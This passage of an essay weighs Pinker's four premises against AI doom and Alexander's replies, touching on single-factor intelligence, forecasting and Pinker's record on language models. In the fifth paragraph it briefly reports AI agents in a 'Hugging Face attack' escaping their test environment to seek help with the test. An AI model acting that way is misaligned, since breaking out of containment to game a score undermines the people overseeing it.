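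Pinker's case has four main premises. The first, which Alexander quotes from the September letter, is that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any real intelligence is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The second is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The third is that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, and the fourth is that estimates of the odds of extinction are "moods with decimal points". These last two appear in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to both men.

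Pinker therefore rejects the most extreme version of the fifth claim, that AI will be dangerous enough to exterminate us. He also questions whether the second claim, that superintelligence is possible, is coherent. He doesn't fit well into either capability denial or danger denial. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the September letter, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

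Alexander answers the first premise with a joke paper from 2017 that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size isn't a single quantity (a snake is long but not tall). He says GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, just as a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. He also cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores.

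This doesn't show that intelligence is a single thing. Older children do better than younger ones at nearly everything, so one factor would describe their scores well too, even if reading and arithmetic were separate skills. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. If every ability keeps rising, AI will eventually surpass people even at the things it does worst. The need for experiments doesn't prevent this, because human scientists have to wait for the same experiments.

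The second premise is true but may offer little protection, because a system can do damage without wanting anything, as with Andreessen's toaster. The agents in the Hugging Face attack needed no ambition beyond a good test score. Mounk reminds Kaplan that they escaped their test environment to look for help with the test.

Pinker's case is stronger when he criticizes the probabilities. The 2022 forecasting tournament didn't settle whose estimates of long-term danger to trust, and nobody has shown that such estimates are reliable. But low estimates express moods as much as high ones do. A reader of Hanania made a similar point in a comment, saying that Pinker gives reasons to doubt the arguments for danger, not reasons to think there is no danger. Like a successful debunking, those reasons return a person to the probability they assigned before hearing the arguments.

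Pinker's forecasting record is mixed. In 2022, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, he was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. A year later, chatbots still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. He has since admitted underestimating how capable language models would become.
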